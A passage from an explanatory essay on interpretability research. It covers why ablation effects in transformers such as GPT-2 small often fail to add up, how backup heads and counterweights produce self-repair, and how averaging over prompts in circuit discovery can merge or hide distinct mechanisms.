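The first term shrinks as N grows, but the second approaches ρ. Taking σ as 1, the standard deviation of the average is:

| Number of items | Independent | Correlation of 0.01 between each pair |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.141 |
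| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.100 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.100 |

If every two items have a correlation of just 0.01, a million items provide no more evidence than 100 independent ones. Similar correlations can arise among test prompts. Wang and colleagues generated 100,000 sentences from only 15 templates. If results for sentences from the same template had a correlation of 0.15, and results for sentences from different templates were uncorrelated, the whole set would provide about as much evidence about a wider range of templates as 100 independent sentences.

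Strong correlation between its parts can change how a material behaves. Near a fluid's critical point, where liquid and vapour become indistinguishable, the motions of distant molecules become correlated. Patches of higher and lower density grow as large as the wavelength of light, and a clear fluid turns cloudy. In a magnet below a certain temperature, neighbouring atoms line up. If half of a set of small magnets point up and half point down, their average magnetisation is zero, even though each one is magnetised.

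Hoover points out that deriving the gas law requires a statistical assumption as well as Newton's mechanics: molecules must be equally likely to move in every direction. Without this assumption, the law can fail however many molecules there are. If they all moved back and forth along one line, with the same mean energy, the pressure on the two end walls would be three times what the law predicts and the pressure on the side walls would be zero. In an ordinary gas, collisions quickly mix up the directions, so the assumption remains true without intervention.

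Averaging over many items removes noise, but not the error that arises when the items respond differently. In a million pairs of people like the two who spend 90 and 50 per cent of extra income, total spending will follow total income very closely while each person's share of income stays fixed. But moving 100 within every pair from the person who spends 50 per cent to the one who spends 90 would raise total spending by 40 million without changing total income.

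### The assumptions side by side

| Assumption | What it requires | Where it fails | What to check in a network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal response | Each member has the same effect per unit of the grouped quantity | Two people who spend 90 and 50 per cent of extra income | Whether equal changes to different members have equal effects on the output |
| Weak coupling | Links between groups are weak in total, compared with links inside them | The first hour in the two rooms, if the partitions were as thick as the wall | Whether the effects of ablating two groups separately add up to the effect of ablating both |
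| Fixed composition | Members keep the same proportions | Blocking the move from state 3 to state 2 | Whether the proportions stay the same across prompts and after interventions |
| Weak dependence | Each item depends on few others, and none dominates | A fluid near its critical point | Whether results for different prompts or components tend to deviate together |
| Invariance under intervention | The relation survives the change one wants to make | Predicting the effect of a permanent tax cut from temporary ones | Whether the relation still holds after changing the grouped quantity or training the model further |

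An explanation does not always need all five. If members respond equally, for example, their proportions do not also have to stay fixed, and either condition is enough without the other. Equal response is the safer basis for predicting the effects of an intervention, because ablating or patching one member of a group usually changes the proportions.

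## Adding up the effects of components

Transformers are a good place to test these assumptions, because with the last normalisation held fixed, their final scores really are a sum with one term per component. For GPT-2 small's choice between two names, this gives

logit difference = a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ + rest

aᵢ = oᵢ · (u_Mary − u_John) / s

Here oᵢ is the vector that component i adds at the final position, and u_Mary and u_John are the columns of the final matrix that produce the two names' scores. The dot means multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. The scale of the last normalisation is s, and the rest covers the token vector and some fixed terms. Researchers call aᵢ the component's direct contribution, and they call the method direct logit attribution.

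Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, computed these contributions in GPT-2 small before and after setting the outputs of the three name movers to zero:

| | Intact model | Name movers ablated |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| 8 backup name movers | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |
| Logit difference of the whole model | 2.57 | 2.29 |

The MLPs and the remaining terms make up the difference between the heads and the whole model. Based on the direct contributions alone, removing the name movers should have left a logit difference of 0.05. The actual difference was 2.29, because the outputs of other heads changed. The backups' contribution roughly tripled, and the combined contribution of the other 133 heads switched from supporting the wrong name to supporting the right one.

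Direct contributions also understate the influence of components that work through others. The S-inhibition heads help mainly by changing where the name movers attend, so much of their influence is counted in the name movers' direct contributions instead of their own. An ablation measures a component's total effect, including its indirect influence, but total effects often don't add up the way direct contributions always do.

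### When either component is enough

Even with only two components, the effects of ablating each one may not add up to the effect of ablating both. Suppose that y = min(1, a + b), the smaller of 1 and a + b, and that a = b = 1, so y is 1. Ablating either component by setting it to zero leaves y at 1, but ablating both lowers y to 0. The gradient, the rate at which y responds to small changes in a or b, is zero because a + b is 2 and a small change keeps it above 1.

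One might try to divide the joint effect fairly between the two. The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, averages the effect of removing each component over every order of removal. If a goes first, removing it costs nothing and removing b then costs 1. If b goes first, the costs are reversed. Each component therefore gets a share of one half. But very different systems give the same shares:

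| Output, with a = b = 1 | Ablate a | Ablate b | Ablate both | Gradient for each | Share of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, a + b) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| (a + b) / 2 | ½ | ½ | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| a × b | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ |

Either component is enough in the first system, and both are necessary in the last. Removing a component has the effect its share suggests only in the middle system. Equal shares are a reasonable way to divide credit, but we can't use them to predict what an ablation will do.

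### Interactions

Interaction terms record what the shares hide. Let e(M) be the drop in the output when someone ablates every component in a set M. The interaction of two components is then

I(a, b) = e(a, b) − e(a) − e(b)

This is 1 for the first system in the table, 0 for the second and −1 for the third. A positive interaction means that the components can stand in for each other, and a negative one means that they need each other. For a set T of any size, the Möbius formula from combinatorics gives

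I(T) = sum over all subsets A of T of (−1)^(|T| − |A|) × e(A)

where |T| is the number of components in T, and ablating nothing has an effect of zero. For a single component, I is just its ordinary ablation effect. Adding up I over all the non-empty subsets of M gives back e(M) exactly. Ablation effects therefore add up for every set of components only if all interactions between two or more of them are zero, which is Wimsatt's linearity condition applied to ablations.

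Ablating components one or two at a time can miss effects that appear only when more are ablated together. If y = min(1, a + b + c) and all three inputs are 1, ablating any one or two of them has no effect, so every pairwise interaction is zero. Ablating all three lowers y to 0, and the whole effect is a third-order interaction. Testing every pair of GPT-2 small's 144 heads is manageable, since there are 10,296 pairs, but testing every subset is not, since there are about 2 × 10⁴³.

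### Attribution patching

Even single effects can be expensive to measure, since each one needs its own run of the model. Attribution patching estimates all of them from one ordinary run and one backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients during training. The estimate for component i is

effect ≈ (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · gradient of the logit difference with respect to xᵢ

where xᵢ is the component's activation and xᵢ′ is the value that would replace it. For zero ablation, this is simply the activation times the gradient.

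The formula is a first-order approximation that assumes the slope of the output at the current activations stays constant up to the replacement value. The estimated effect of ablating several components is then the sum of their separate estimates, so the method treats every interaction as zero. For min(1, a + b), it estimates zero effect from ablating either component or both.

Gong and colleagues tested how well various methods find GPT-2 small's eight backup name movers among the 141 heads left after excluding the three name movers. They scored each method by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head, so guessing would score 0.5. Ablating heads one at a time scored 0.60, and attribution patching scored 0.65. Attribution patching rose to 0.91 when they also computed the gradients with the name movers removed and ranked heads by how much their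 estimated effects increased. The linear approximation was therefore much less of a problem than applying it only to the intact model.

### Backups that single ablations miss

The same researchers compared joint ablations with the sums of single ones, starting from the intact logit difference of 2.57:

| Heads ablated | Sum of single effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
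| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

For random sets of the same number of heads, the joint effect was roughly equal to the sum of the heads' individual effects. So additivity is a fair assumption for arbitrary heads in this model, but not for heads that do the same job.

In the table, the joint effect within each group is close to the sum of the single effects, so the interaction is mainly between the groups. If we treat the two groups as single components, their interaction is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72, more than half of the joint effect. The eleven heads together do not account for the whole behaviour, since about half of the logit difference remains without them.

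To check that the backups' response matters, Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers and then held the backups at the outputs they have in the intact model. The logit difference fell by 0.57 more than it did with the ablation alone, so the change in the backups' outputs was helping to maintain the model's performance.

They also proved that some backups are invisible in the intact model. Their construction has a main path, a backup b and an irrelevant component n. Let q be 1 if the main path is present and 0 if someone has removed it. The output is

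output = base + (q + (1 − q) × b) × w

where w is a fixed vector of scores, both b and n are 1, and n does not appear in the formula at all. With the main path present, q is 1 and the coefficient of w is 1 whatever b does. Ablating b changes nothing, and so does ablating n. Both gradients are zero and both activations are 1. Any score computed from a component's activation, gradient and single-ablation effect must therefore rank b and n equally. Once the main path is gone, b supplies the whole of w, and ablating it removes w from the output, while n still does nothing.

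This proves that such cases can exist, but it doesn't show that GPT-2 small contains one. Its documented backups are not perfectly dormant, and their attention in the intact model also helps identify them. On average, they attend to the right name about six times as strongly as other heads do, and ranking heads by that attention alone scored 0.96. But this method requires already knowing what a backup name mover should attend to.

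Gong and colleagues' method needs less knowledge of the task, though someone must still supply the main path. It ablates each head once with the name movers present and once with them removed, then ranks heads by how much the size of the effect grows. The change in a head's effect equals the sum of all the interactions that link it to the removed heads. With three name movers, these are three pairs, three triples and one set of four, which don't have to be measured separately. The method scored 0.94, and a version restricted to pairs scored 0.93, so higher-order interactions added little to the search.

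When the researchers instead removed other sets of three heads, chosen so that removing them would do similar damage, the score fell to about 0.40. The backups therefore compensate for these name movers in particular. Evidence from other tasks is weaker. Across four kinds of heads in GPT-2 small, the average rank correlation between a head's score and the repair it carried out was only 0.12.

### Opposition that ablation releases

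Self-repair is the partial survival of a behaviour after an ablation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that it mostly happens because some components always counteract the main signal in proportion to its strength. On their view, removing the signal weakens this opposition, so the output recovers and a backup mechanism seems to have switched on when none has.

Their main experiments used four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. Each prompt asked whether a statement was true or false, and was paired with a prompt that differed only in the attribute asserted, which reversed the correct answer. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, accounted for 53 to 57 per cent of the effect on the verdict.

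An ordinary ablation is all or nothing, so they varied the core's signal gradually. Let x be a core neuron's activation on a prompt and x′ its activation on the partner. With m = (x + x′) / 2 and Δ = x′ − x, they set the activation to

m − (λ / 2) × Δ

The number λ is the dose. A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 sets it halfway between its values on the two prompts, and −1 gives it the value from the partner prompt. Solving for λ gives a dose of 2(m − v) / Δ for any ablation that sets the neuron to a value v.

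Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. Zero ablation then has a dose of −1.5 on the true statement, which goes beyond a complete swap. On the false statement the dose is +1.5, so the ablation strengthens the neuron's signal for "false". The doses from mean ablation are centred on zero if the reference texts are balanced, but the dose for an individual prompt can be far from zero. In GPT-2 small, the dose from mean ablation of head 9.6 fell outside the range from −1 to 1 for 40 per cent of prompt pairs.

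At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much a later component contributed to the right verdict. They replaced its activation with its value on the partner prompt, with the core dosed there too, and recorded how far the gap between the right and wrong answers fell. Between doses of −1 and 1, they found approximately

E = own + γ × λ

where E is the component's contribution, own is the part that does not depend on the core's signal, and γ is the component's fixed response to that signal. They call a component a counterweight if γ is negative and a relay if it is positive.

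In the Mistral model, neuron 8773 in layer 31 has own = −0.39 and γ = −0.40, so it lowers the gap by about 0.79 in the intact model. It lowers the gap by 0.39 at a dose of 0 and has almost no effect at −1. Its contribution therefore rises by 0.40 between the intact model and a dose of 0. Someone who compared only those two conditions might conclude that the neuron was compensating, although it was still reducing the model's preference for the right answer.

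They tested 81 later components, mostly individual neurons, along with directions in the outputs of heads and MLPs. Of these, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero: 52 counterweights and 16 relays. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 also predicted contributions at ½ and −½, explaining 65 to 91 per cent of the variance, depending on the model. The size of γ tended to be larger where a component's input weights lined up with the core's output, so it reflects something in the trained network and not just the experiment.

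The evidence for an exactly straight line is weaker than the figure of 68 suggests. The researchers counted a component as following the law if its slope was not zero, however badly the line fitted. The extra doses lie between the fitted ones, so almost any smooth curve would have predicted the responses to them fairly well, and a quadratic curve did better than the line. Beyond a dose of −1, the responses level off and the law fails. The researchers also picked the 81 components for promoting or suppressing words such as "true" and "fake", rather than at random.

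Ahmad and colleagues repeated the experiment on the indirect object circuit, with name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core. Seven of the ten later heads they tested followed the law, all as counterweights. Copy-suppression head 10.7 had a slope of −0.89, while no backup name mover had a slope steeper than −0.13. This fits the direct contributions that Gong and colleagues measured after ablating the name movers. The backups gained 1.11 in total, and the 133 heads that were neither name movers nor backups, including 10.7, gained 1.17.

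### Telling the two accounts apart

The accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a perfectly dormant backup can satisfy the law exactly. In the proof about invisible backups, q was either 1 or 0. If we let it take values in between, the effect of ablating b is (1 − q) × w, which grows linearly as the main path weakens. With q as the dose, this is the law with own = 1 and γ = −1.

One fitted component, neuron 4907 in layer 24 of the Mistral model, is very similar to this case, with own = 0.095 and γ = −0.093. According to the fit, it contributes almost nothing in the intact model and about 0.19 when the core carries the opposite signal. It counts as a counterweight, but "standing opposition" describes it badly because there is hardly any opposition in the intact model to release.

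The shape of the curve distinguishes a switch from a fixed response. If a component switches on, its curve stays flat while the signal weakens a little, then turns upwards past some threshold, whereas a fixed response has the same slope from the start. Weakening the signal in many small steps close to the intact model, and measuring each backup separately, would settle which it is. The nearest existing test comes from Gong and colleagues, who scaled down the name movers in steps of a quarter. The average effect of then ablating a backup rose from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. These almost equal increases count against a threshold, at least for the backups on average.

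Individual heads may still behave differently. Backup head 10.6 had no reliable slope in the dose experiment, yet its direct contribution rose from 0.07 to 0.21 when Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers. The two experiments differ in several ways, including what they measured and whether they altered the third name mover, so this does not show that 10.6 becomes active only under ablation. But Ahmad and colleagues accept that they have not ruled out such components, and 10.6 is an obvious head to test.

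Whether a recovery comes from less opposition or more support is a separate matter, and one can settle it by accounting. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, ablated heads that retrieve the right name and split the repair exactly:

removed contribution − loss at the output = release + backup response + normalisation

Release is the drop in opposition from copy-suppression heads, and the backup response is the net change in the direct contributions of all other surviving heads and MLPs. Both can occur in the same model. In GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small, ablating ten heads led to a repair of 0.97, of which release accounted for 0.32 and the backup response for 0.51.

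In the Pythia family, whose members all trained on the same data, the mix varied enormously:

| Model | Removed contribution | Release | Backup response | Normalisation | Loss at the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.02 | 0.05 | −0.23 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

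A negative loss means that the model preferred the right name more strongly after the damage than before. The smallest model recovered mostly through release and the 1B model entirely through other components, while the largest recovered less than a third of what it had lost. No single account of self-repair fits all of these results. Because the larger models repair themselves less, ablating their heads understates the heads' direct contributions less than it does in the small models.

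This accounting is also limited because the backup response is a net sum. In the 12B model, the direct contributions of the surviving heads, excluding the copy-suppression heads, changed by only 0.07 in total. Yet when Gupta and colleagues held 34 of the responding heads at their ordinary outputs, the loss grew by 0.30. This may be because helpful and harmful changes largely cancelled in the total. The backup category can also include opposing heads that nobody has identified as copy-suppression heads, and any weakening of their opposition would count as backup.

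In a further experiment, Gupta and colleagues stopped selected later heads from reading the retrieval heads' output, but let the rest of the network read it. The copy-suppression heads still opposed the right name less, but the backup heads hardly responded. This suggests that copy suppression depends on reading the retrieval heads directly, whereas the backup heads depend on wider changes in the network.

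If responses are roughly linear in the dose, the departure from additivity at least follows a regular pattern. The linear law describes a pairwise interaction of fixed strength, so one could predict many joint ablations from measured single effects and slopes. Such predictions would be wrong for head 11.10, whose response to the core was curved until Ahmad and colleagues also controlled head 10.7, after which it was almost straight. How 11.10 responds to the name movers depends on the behaviour of 10.7, so the interaction is three-way.

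### Arithmetic as a sum of heuristics

Adding up the effects of many weak components can still explain a behaviour when each component affects the output directly. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) proposes that language models do simple arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a procedure such as column addition. Many neurons each respond to a simple numerical pattern and raise the scores of answers that fit it. One neuron in layer 30, for example, most strongly raises the scores of "5", "005" and "05". The researchers class it under two heuristics, one for results that match the digit pattern 005 and one for results between 4 and 6.

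An invented example shows how such vague hints can give an exact answer. Suppose that the prompt is "47 + 38 =" and that three neurons are active, each adding 1 to the logits of certain numbers:

| Neuron raises | 75 | 84 | 85 | 95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 to 99 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 70 to 89 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Numbers ending in 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

No single neuron picks out 85, but it is the only number that all three support. The order of the neurons does not matter, and neurons in the same layer cannot receive one another's outputs, so for them the sum describes how the answer is produced as well as how much each neuron adds to the score. The sum also predicts particular mistakes, such as a tie between all the numbers from 80 to 89 if the last neuron were removed.

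Even in this case, the neurons' separate effects on accuracy need not add up to their combined effect. If several neurons supported each pattern, removing one might not change any answer, while removing the last of them could make many answers wrong. One can add up the neurons' contributions to the logits, but must then determine which answer has the highest total.

The sum also starts late in the computation. A neuron that responds to results between 4 and 6 needs an input that already carries information about the result. The list of heuristics does not explain how earlier heads and MLPs produced that information from the two numbers in the prompt, or why training produced these patterns and not others. If later layers react to the loss of a neuron as they do to the loss of a name mover, the neuron's direct contribution will not predict the effect of removing it.

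## Averaging over inputs

If a language model does arithmetic with a bag of heuristics, different sums activate different neurons. A researcher who scores the neurons on a thousand sums and averages the results may get a list of important neurons that never all fire on the same sum. Most methods for finding circuits average in this way.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, describe the usual procedure. Researchers collect prompts for a task and pair each one with an altered prompt. They treat the network as a graph whose connections carry the output of one component to a later one. GPT-2 small has 32,491 such connections. Using patching or a gradient estimate, they score every connection on every prompt and take the mean:

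mean score of a connection = (score on prompt 1 + … + score on prompt n) / n

Researchers then keep the connections with the largest mean scores, either a fixed share or enough to reach a target faithfulness, typically 0.8. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) describes a version that averages the signed scores and uses absolute values only for ranking. The procedure always yields a single circuit, whether or not the network processes all the prompts in the same way. Researchers make a similar assumption when they average activations to find a direction for a broad trait such as refusal.

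Consider a network with four components whose contributions to the logit difference simply add up, and two equally common kinds of prompt:

| Component | First kind | Second kind | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Whole network | 2.1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |

A researcher who keeps the top three components gets A, B and D. A and B seem to work together, but no prompt uses both. Their means would be the same if each contributed 0.5 on every prompt. C is left out because its effects cancel in the mean, even though it has a larger effect than D on every prompt. Average performance doesn't reveal the omission either. The circuit produces a logit difference of 1.1 on every prompt, which equals the network's mean, so its faithfulness calculated from the means is 1 even though it is wrong by 1 on each prompt.

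Effects sometimes change sign between prompts in real networks. Wu and colleagues found a circuit on one prompt that should have made plural verbs more likely, but patching it on another prompt made singular verbs more likely.

### One circuit for two tasks

Rai and colleagues tested what happens when a dataset mixes two tasks on purpose. One was addition. The other was entity binding, in which a prompt might state that the key is in box D and the rose in box C, and the model has to name the object in box D. They kept the top 5 per cent of connections in Llama-3.1-8B and measured each circuit's faithfulness on both tasks:

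| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

A negative score means the circuit did worse than the network with everything ablated. Each single-task circuit is therefore nearly useless on the other task, but the mixed circuit does at least as well on each task as the circuit made for that task. Someone who saw only the mixed circuit's scores could easily conclude that the two tasks share a mechanism.

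Of the connections in the mixed circuit, 28 per cent appear in both single-task circuits, 15 per cent only in the addition circuit, 55 per cent only in the entity-binding circuit and 2 per cent in neither. Because all three circuits are the same size, the mixed circuit contains only 43 per cent of the addition circuit's connections, yet it does equally well at addition. More than half of the addition circuit's connections were therefore either unnecessary or replaceable.

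Mixing does not always have this result. The scores above come from a method called EAP-IG, which averages gradients over several steps between the altered prompt and the original. When Rai and colleagues used plain attribution patching, the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on addition and only 0.08 on entity binding. Averaging can therefore merge two mechanisms or mostly discard one of them. Mechanisms can merge even when the mixture is uneven. In GPT-2 small, a circuit for indirect object identification and sequence completion reached 88 per cent of the name-only circuit's faithfulness once name prompts made up 30 per cent of the data.

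### Variants of one task

Researchers rarely mix addition prompts with box prompts by accident, but they often mix prompts that differ in wording or difficulty. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks. For example, they replaced the names in indirect object identification with "Person X" and "Person Y", or changed which of eight objects an entity-binding prompt asked about. For pairs of variants that differed in one respect, they found a circuit on each variant and tested it on the other. They counted a transfer as a failure if the transferred circuit was less faithful than the circuit found on the test variant by more than the noise, which they estimated by resampling the test prompts.

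| Task | Both directions transfer | One direction | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |

About three-quarters of the pairs come from entity binding, so the totals mostly reflect that task. In sequence completion, where the model continues a repeated pattern, every pair transferred in both directions.

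Circuits most often transferred in only one direction, and some of the differences were large. When Qwen2.5-7B had to name the eighth object, the circuit found on such prompts scored 0.93, while the circuit found on first-object prompts scored 0.27. On first-object prompts, the eighth-object circuit scored 1.22 and the first-object circuit scored 0.80. A score above 1 means that the circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the full network does. The network may use an extra mechanism for later objects, or the same mechanism may need more of its connections for them.

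Rai and colleagues regard the seven pairs in which neither direction transferred as their strongest evidence of different mechanisms. Four are variants of indirect object identification, including the change from names to letters in all three models they tested. The other three involve the eighth object in entity binding. These failures are partial. The worst score was 0.39, far above the addition circuit's −0.17 on entity binding, and one transfer counted as a failure with a score of 0.92 against 0.98. A few of the smaller failures may also be noise, because the noise estimate covers only the choice of test prompts and not how much the circuits would change if someone found them again on new prompts.

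### Sorting the prompts first

Rai and colleagues propose sorting prompts into groups before averaging. For each prompt, they find the smallest set of connections that accounts for 99 per cent of the total absolute score, and mark every connection as in or out of that set. They compress this list to 20 numbers, group similar prompts with a standard clustering algorithm, and find one circuit per group. The clustering uses no information about which task or variant a prompt belongs to.

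In all three models, every group contained prompts from only one task. The grouping also mostly separated the variants in the seven pairs where neither circuit transferred. All the name prompts and 87 to 99 per cent of the entity-binding prompts fell into groups dominated by one variant, compared with 50 per cent expected from random assignment. The resulting circuits clearly covered different variants in four of the seven pairs, while random groups showed a boundary between variants in two.

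On the other 129 pairs, the groups were not consistently better than random ones. The researchers also had to set the number of groups within each task, because the automatic rule typically produced ten when there were only two or three variants. A clustering algorithm divides any dataset into the number of groups it is given, so the groups are only hypotheses about where mechanisms differ, as Rai and colleagues acknowledge. The method can also miss differences because it marks connections only as in or out, which discards the sign of their effects. A component like C, which raises the right answer on some prompts and lowers it on others, would look the same on both.

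### Different circuits with one function

The opposite mistake is to infer two mechanisms from two different circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues studied this with a copying task. Each prompt contains five random words, a sixth word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again, and the model should continue with the sixth. The rule is the same whether the words are rare or common. They sorted words into four bands by frequency in the training text and added a control condition that mixed the bands. They extracted three circuits per condition in each of five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, for a total of 75 circuits. Their search method, ACDC, tests connections one at a time and removes those that hardly affect the output.

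The circuits differed by band. The overlap between two circuits can be measured as the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. In the largest model, overlap averaged 0.385 for circuits from the same band and 0.366 for circuits from different bands. The gap is small but statistically reliable, as it was in all five models. In the four larger models, the circuits for rarer words were also bigger. One might conclude that the models process rare and common words differently.

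To test this, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the core of connections found in all five conditions and added those found in only one band. If these extra connections were specialised, they should mainly raise accuracy on that band. In the largest model, they raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own band and by 73.3 points on the others, while the same number of random connections added one point. A broader core of connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99 per cent of the full circuits' performance in every model above 70 million parameters. In those models, the researchers copied the residual stream at the final position from a prompt in one band to a prompt in another. The model then gave the first prompt's answer at least 94 per cent of the time, about as often as when both prompts came from the same band.

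The probable explanation is redundancy. If several routes through the network can do the same job, a search that removes connections one by one must keep some and drop others, and tiny differences between prompts can determine which ones it keeps. This fits the finding that 87 to 93 per cent of the connections specific to one band appeared in only one of its three extractions. Exhaustive searches of toy networks have also found many different circuits that explain the same behaviour equally well.

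A test that finds no specialisation is informative only if it would have detected any that existed. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token of the prompt determined whether the model should copy a word from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. Six of these used different components for the two rules. Ablating attention heads in their later layers damaged copying and spared the memorised answers, while ablating their MLPs did the reverse.

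The same analysis detected the difference in all six. Circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.79, compared with 0.21 for circuits for different rules. Connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The method can therefore probably detect specialisation, although two rules deliberately built into a small network are easier to separate than mechanisms that arose in ordinary training.

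The result also depended on how strictly the researchers isolated a circuit. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, including connections that the search rejected. By this standard, the core common to all five conditions in Pythia-1.4B reached about 97 per cent accuracy. When Bayat Makou and colleagues kept only the connections that the search had selected, it reached about 12 per cent. The looser test therefore makes a very incomplete circuit look almost complete. It also hides differences between circuits, because it restores much of what distinguishes them.

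These experiments used one family of models and mainly one task. In a smaller replication on subject–verb agreement, connections specific to one band again helped on the other bands, but the circuits for rarer words were no longer consistently larger.

### Overlap and transfer

Both sets of experiments suggest judging circuits by whether they transfer, and not by how much they overlap:

| Prompts compared | Network | Overlap | Transfer |
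|---|---|---|---|
| Copying and memorised answers | Small transformers | 0.21 | None |
| Names and letters | GPT-2 small | 0.30 | Partial: 0.56 instead of 0.83, and 0.60 instead of 0.73 |
| Sums of two and of three numbers | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.36 | Full, in both directions |
| Rarer and commoner words | Pythia-1.4B | 0.37 | Almost full, for connections specific to one band |
| First and eighth object | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.45 | Partial: 0.52 instead of 0.91, and 0.79 instead of 0.97 |

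The overlaps come from different methods and circuit sizes, so they are only roughly comparable. But even within one model and method, the two addition circuits overlap less than the two entity-binding circuits and transfer much better. This is partly because overlap is low even between circuits from two halves of the same set of prompts, for which Rai and colleagues found an overlap of only 0.58. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs of variants that transferred both ways and 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way.

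Transfer in one direction is harder to interpret. In Pythia-1.4B, whole circuits found on rarer words reached 92.1 per cent accuracy on more common words, but circuits found on more common words reached only 71.7 per cent on rarer ones. Rai and colleagues would probably count this as a one-way transfer. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute it to size, since the circuits for rarer words contain most of the connections in the other circuits, plus some more. Size cannot fully explain the 86 one-way pairs, because all the circuits there had the same share of connections. But the Pythia result does show that transfer can fail in one direction without a second mechanism.

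Transfer tests also work only on circuits that come from separate groups of prompts. The mixed circuit for addition and entity binding transfers to both tasks because it combines their mechanisms. A researcher who suspects that a task has two mechanisms should therefore split the prompts into groups and extract a circuit from each group several times. They should then check whether circuits transfer less well between groups than between repeated extractions from the same group.

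### Circuits for single prompts

Even full transfer shows only that the same connections suffice for both sets of prompts, and they may carry different information in each. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) avoid averaging by tracing a separate circuit for each prompt. They begin with the components that directly affect the answer's logit. Whenever an attention head in the trace attends from one token to another, they identify which earlier components made it attend there, and along which directions those components wrote to the residual stream. They remove the strongest contributions one after another until the attention weight falls below a threshold. The removed contributions become connections in the circuit, and the heads that wrote them are then traced in the same way.

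For indirect object identification, the resulting circuits form distinct families. The family depends mainly on the order of the names in GPT-2 small, and on smaller changes of wording in Pythia-160M. Heads receive systematically different signals in different families, so a head can keep its role while the information that directs it changes. When Franco and colleagues used prompts in four languages, the circuits shared components across languages, but the signals were often specific to one language.

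Transfer tests by Rai and colleagues support the finding about name order. In GPT-2 small, the circuit found on prompts that name Mary first scored 0.52 on prompts that name John first, compared with 0.85 for the circuit made for those prompts. In the other direction, the scores were close, at 0.55 and 0.59. An average over both orders would therefore hide a real but partial difference.

Tracing single prompts has limits too. Franco and colleagues' method explains why attention heads attend where they do, which is only part of how the network produces its answer. It also yields a separate circuit for each prompt. To explain a regularity across prompts, researchers still have to group these circuits and show that the circuits in each group share a mechanism.

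### How much a circuit depends on the sample

The circuit a method finds can also depend on details irrelevant to the task. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports that, in experiments on indirect object identification, attribution patching found different circuits when only the names changed. ACDC's circuits changed with the order in which it searched each layer's heads.

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) explains how small fluctuations become large differences. A connection's score varies from prompt to prompt even when researchers compute it exactly. Averaging over a limited sample leaves some of this variation in the mean, which can then determine whether the connection passes the cutoff. If two connections have true means of 0.101 and 0.099 and only one can be kept, a new sample may easily reverse their order. Bayat Makou and colleagues found direct evidence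 of this. When they ranked connections by a separate measure of importance, those specific to one frequency band mostly fell beyond the cutoff, while those in the shared core ranked well inside it.

A gradient score may contain another questionable average, even on a single prompt. EAP-IG averages the gradient over its steps and multiplies the result by the total change in the activation. This treats the activation as if it changed by the same amount at every step. Suppose there are two steps, with a gradient of 2 in the first and 0 in the second, and the activation rises by 1 entirely in the second. EAP-IG gives 1 × (2 + 0) / 2 = 1, although the activation changed only when it had no effect. Wu and colleagues multiply each step's gradient by the change in that step, which gives 2 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0. Their circuits from different samples of 1,000 prompts from the same source overlapped at least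 as much as those from EAP-IG.

Better scores did not remove the differences between wordings. Wu and colleagues found circuits for subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, one prompt at a time. These circuits fell into two groups according to sentence template, with almost no overlap between the groups. They conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because people can phrase a task in endlessly many ways. But their evidence is mainly about overlap, and the copying experiments show that circuits with little overlap can do the same job. A circuit found on a few templates still needs testing on others before anyone uses it to predict or change the model's behaviour in general.

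### Good on average, wrong on single prompts

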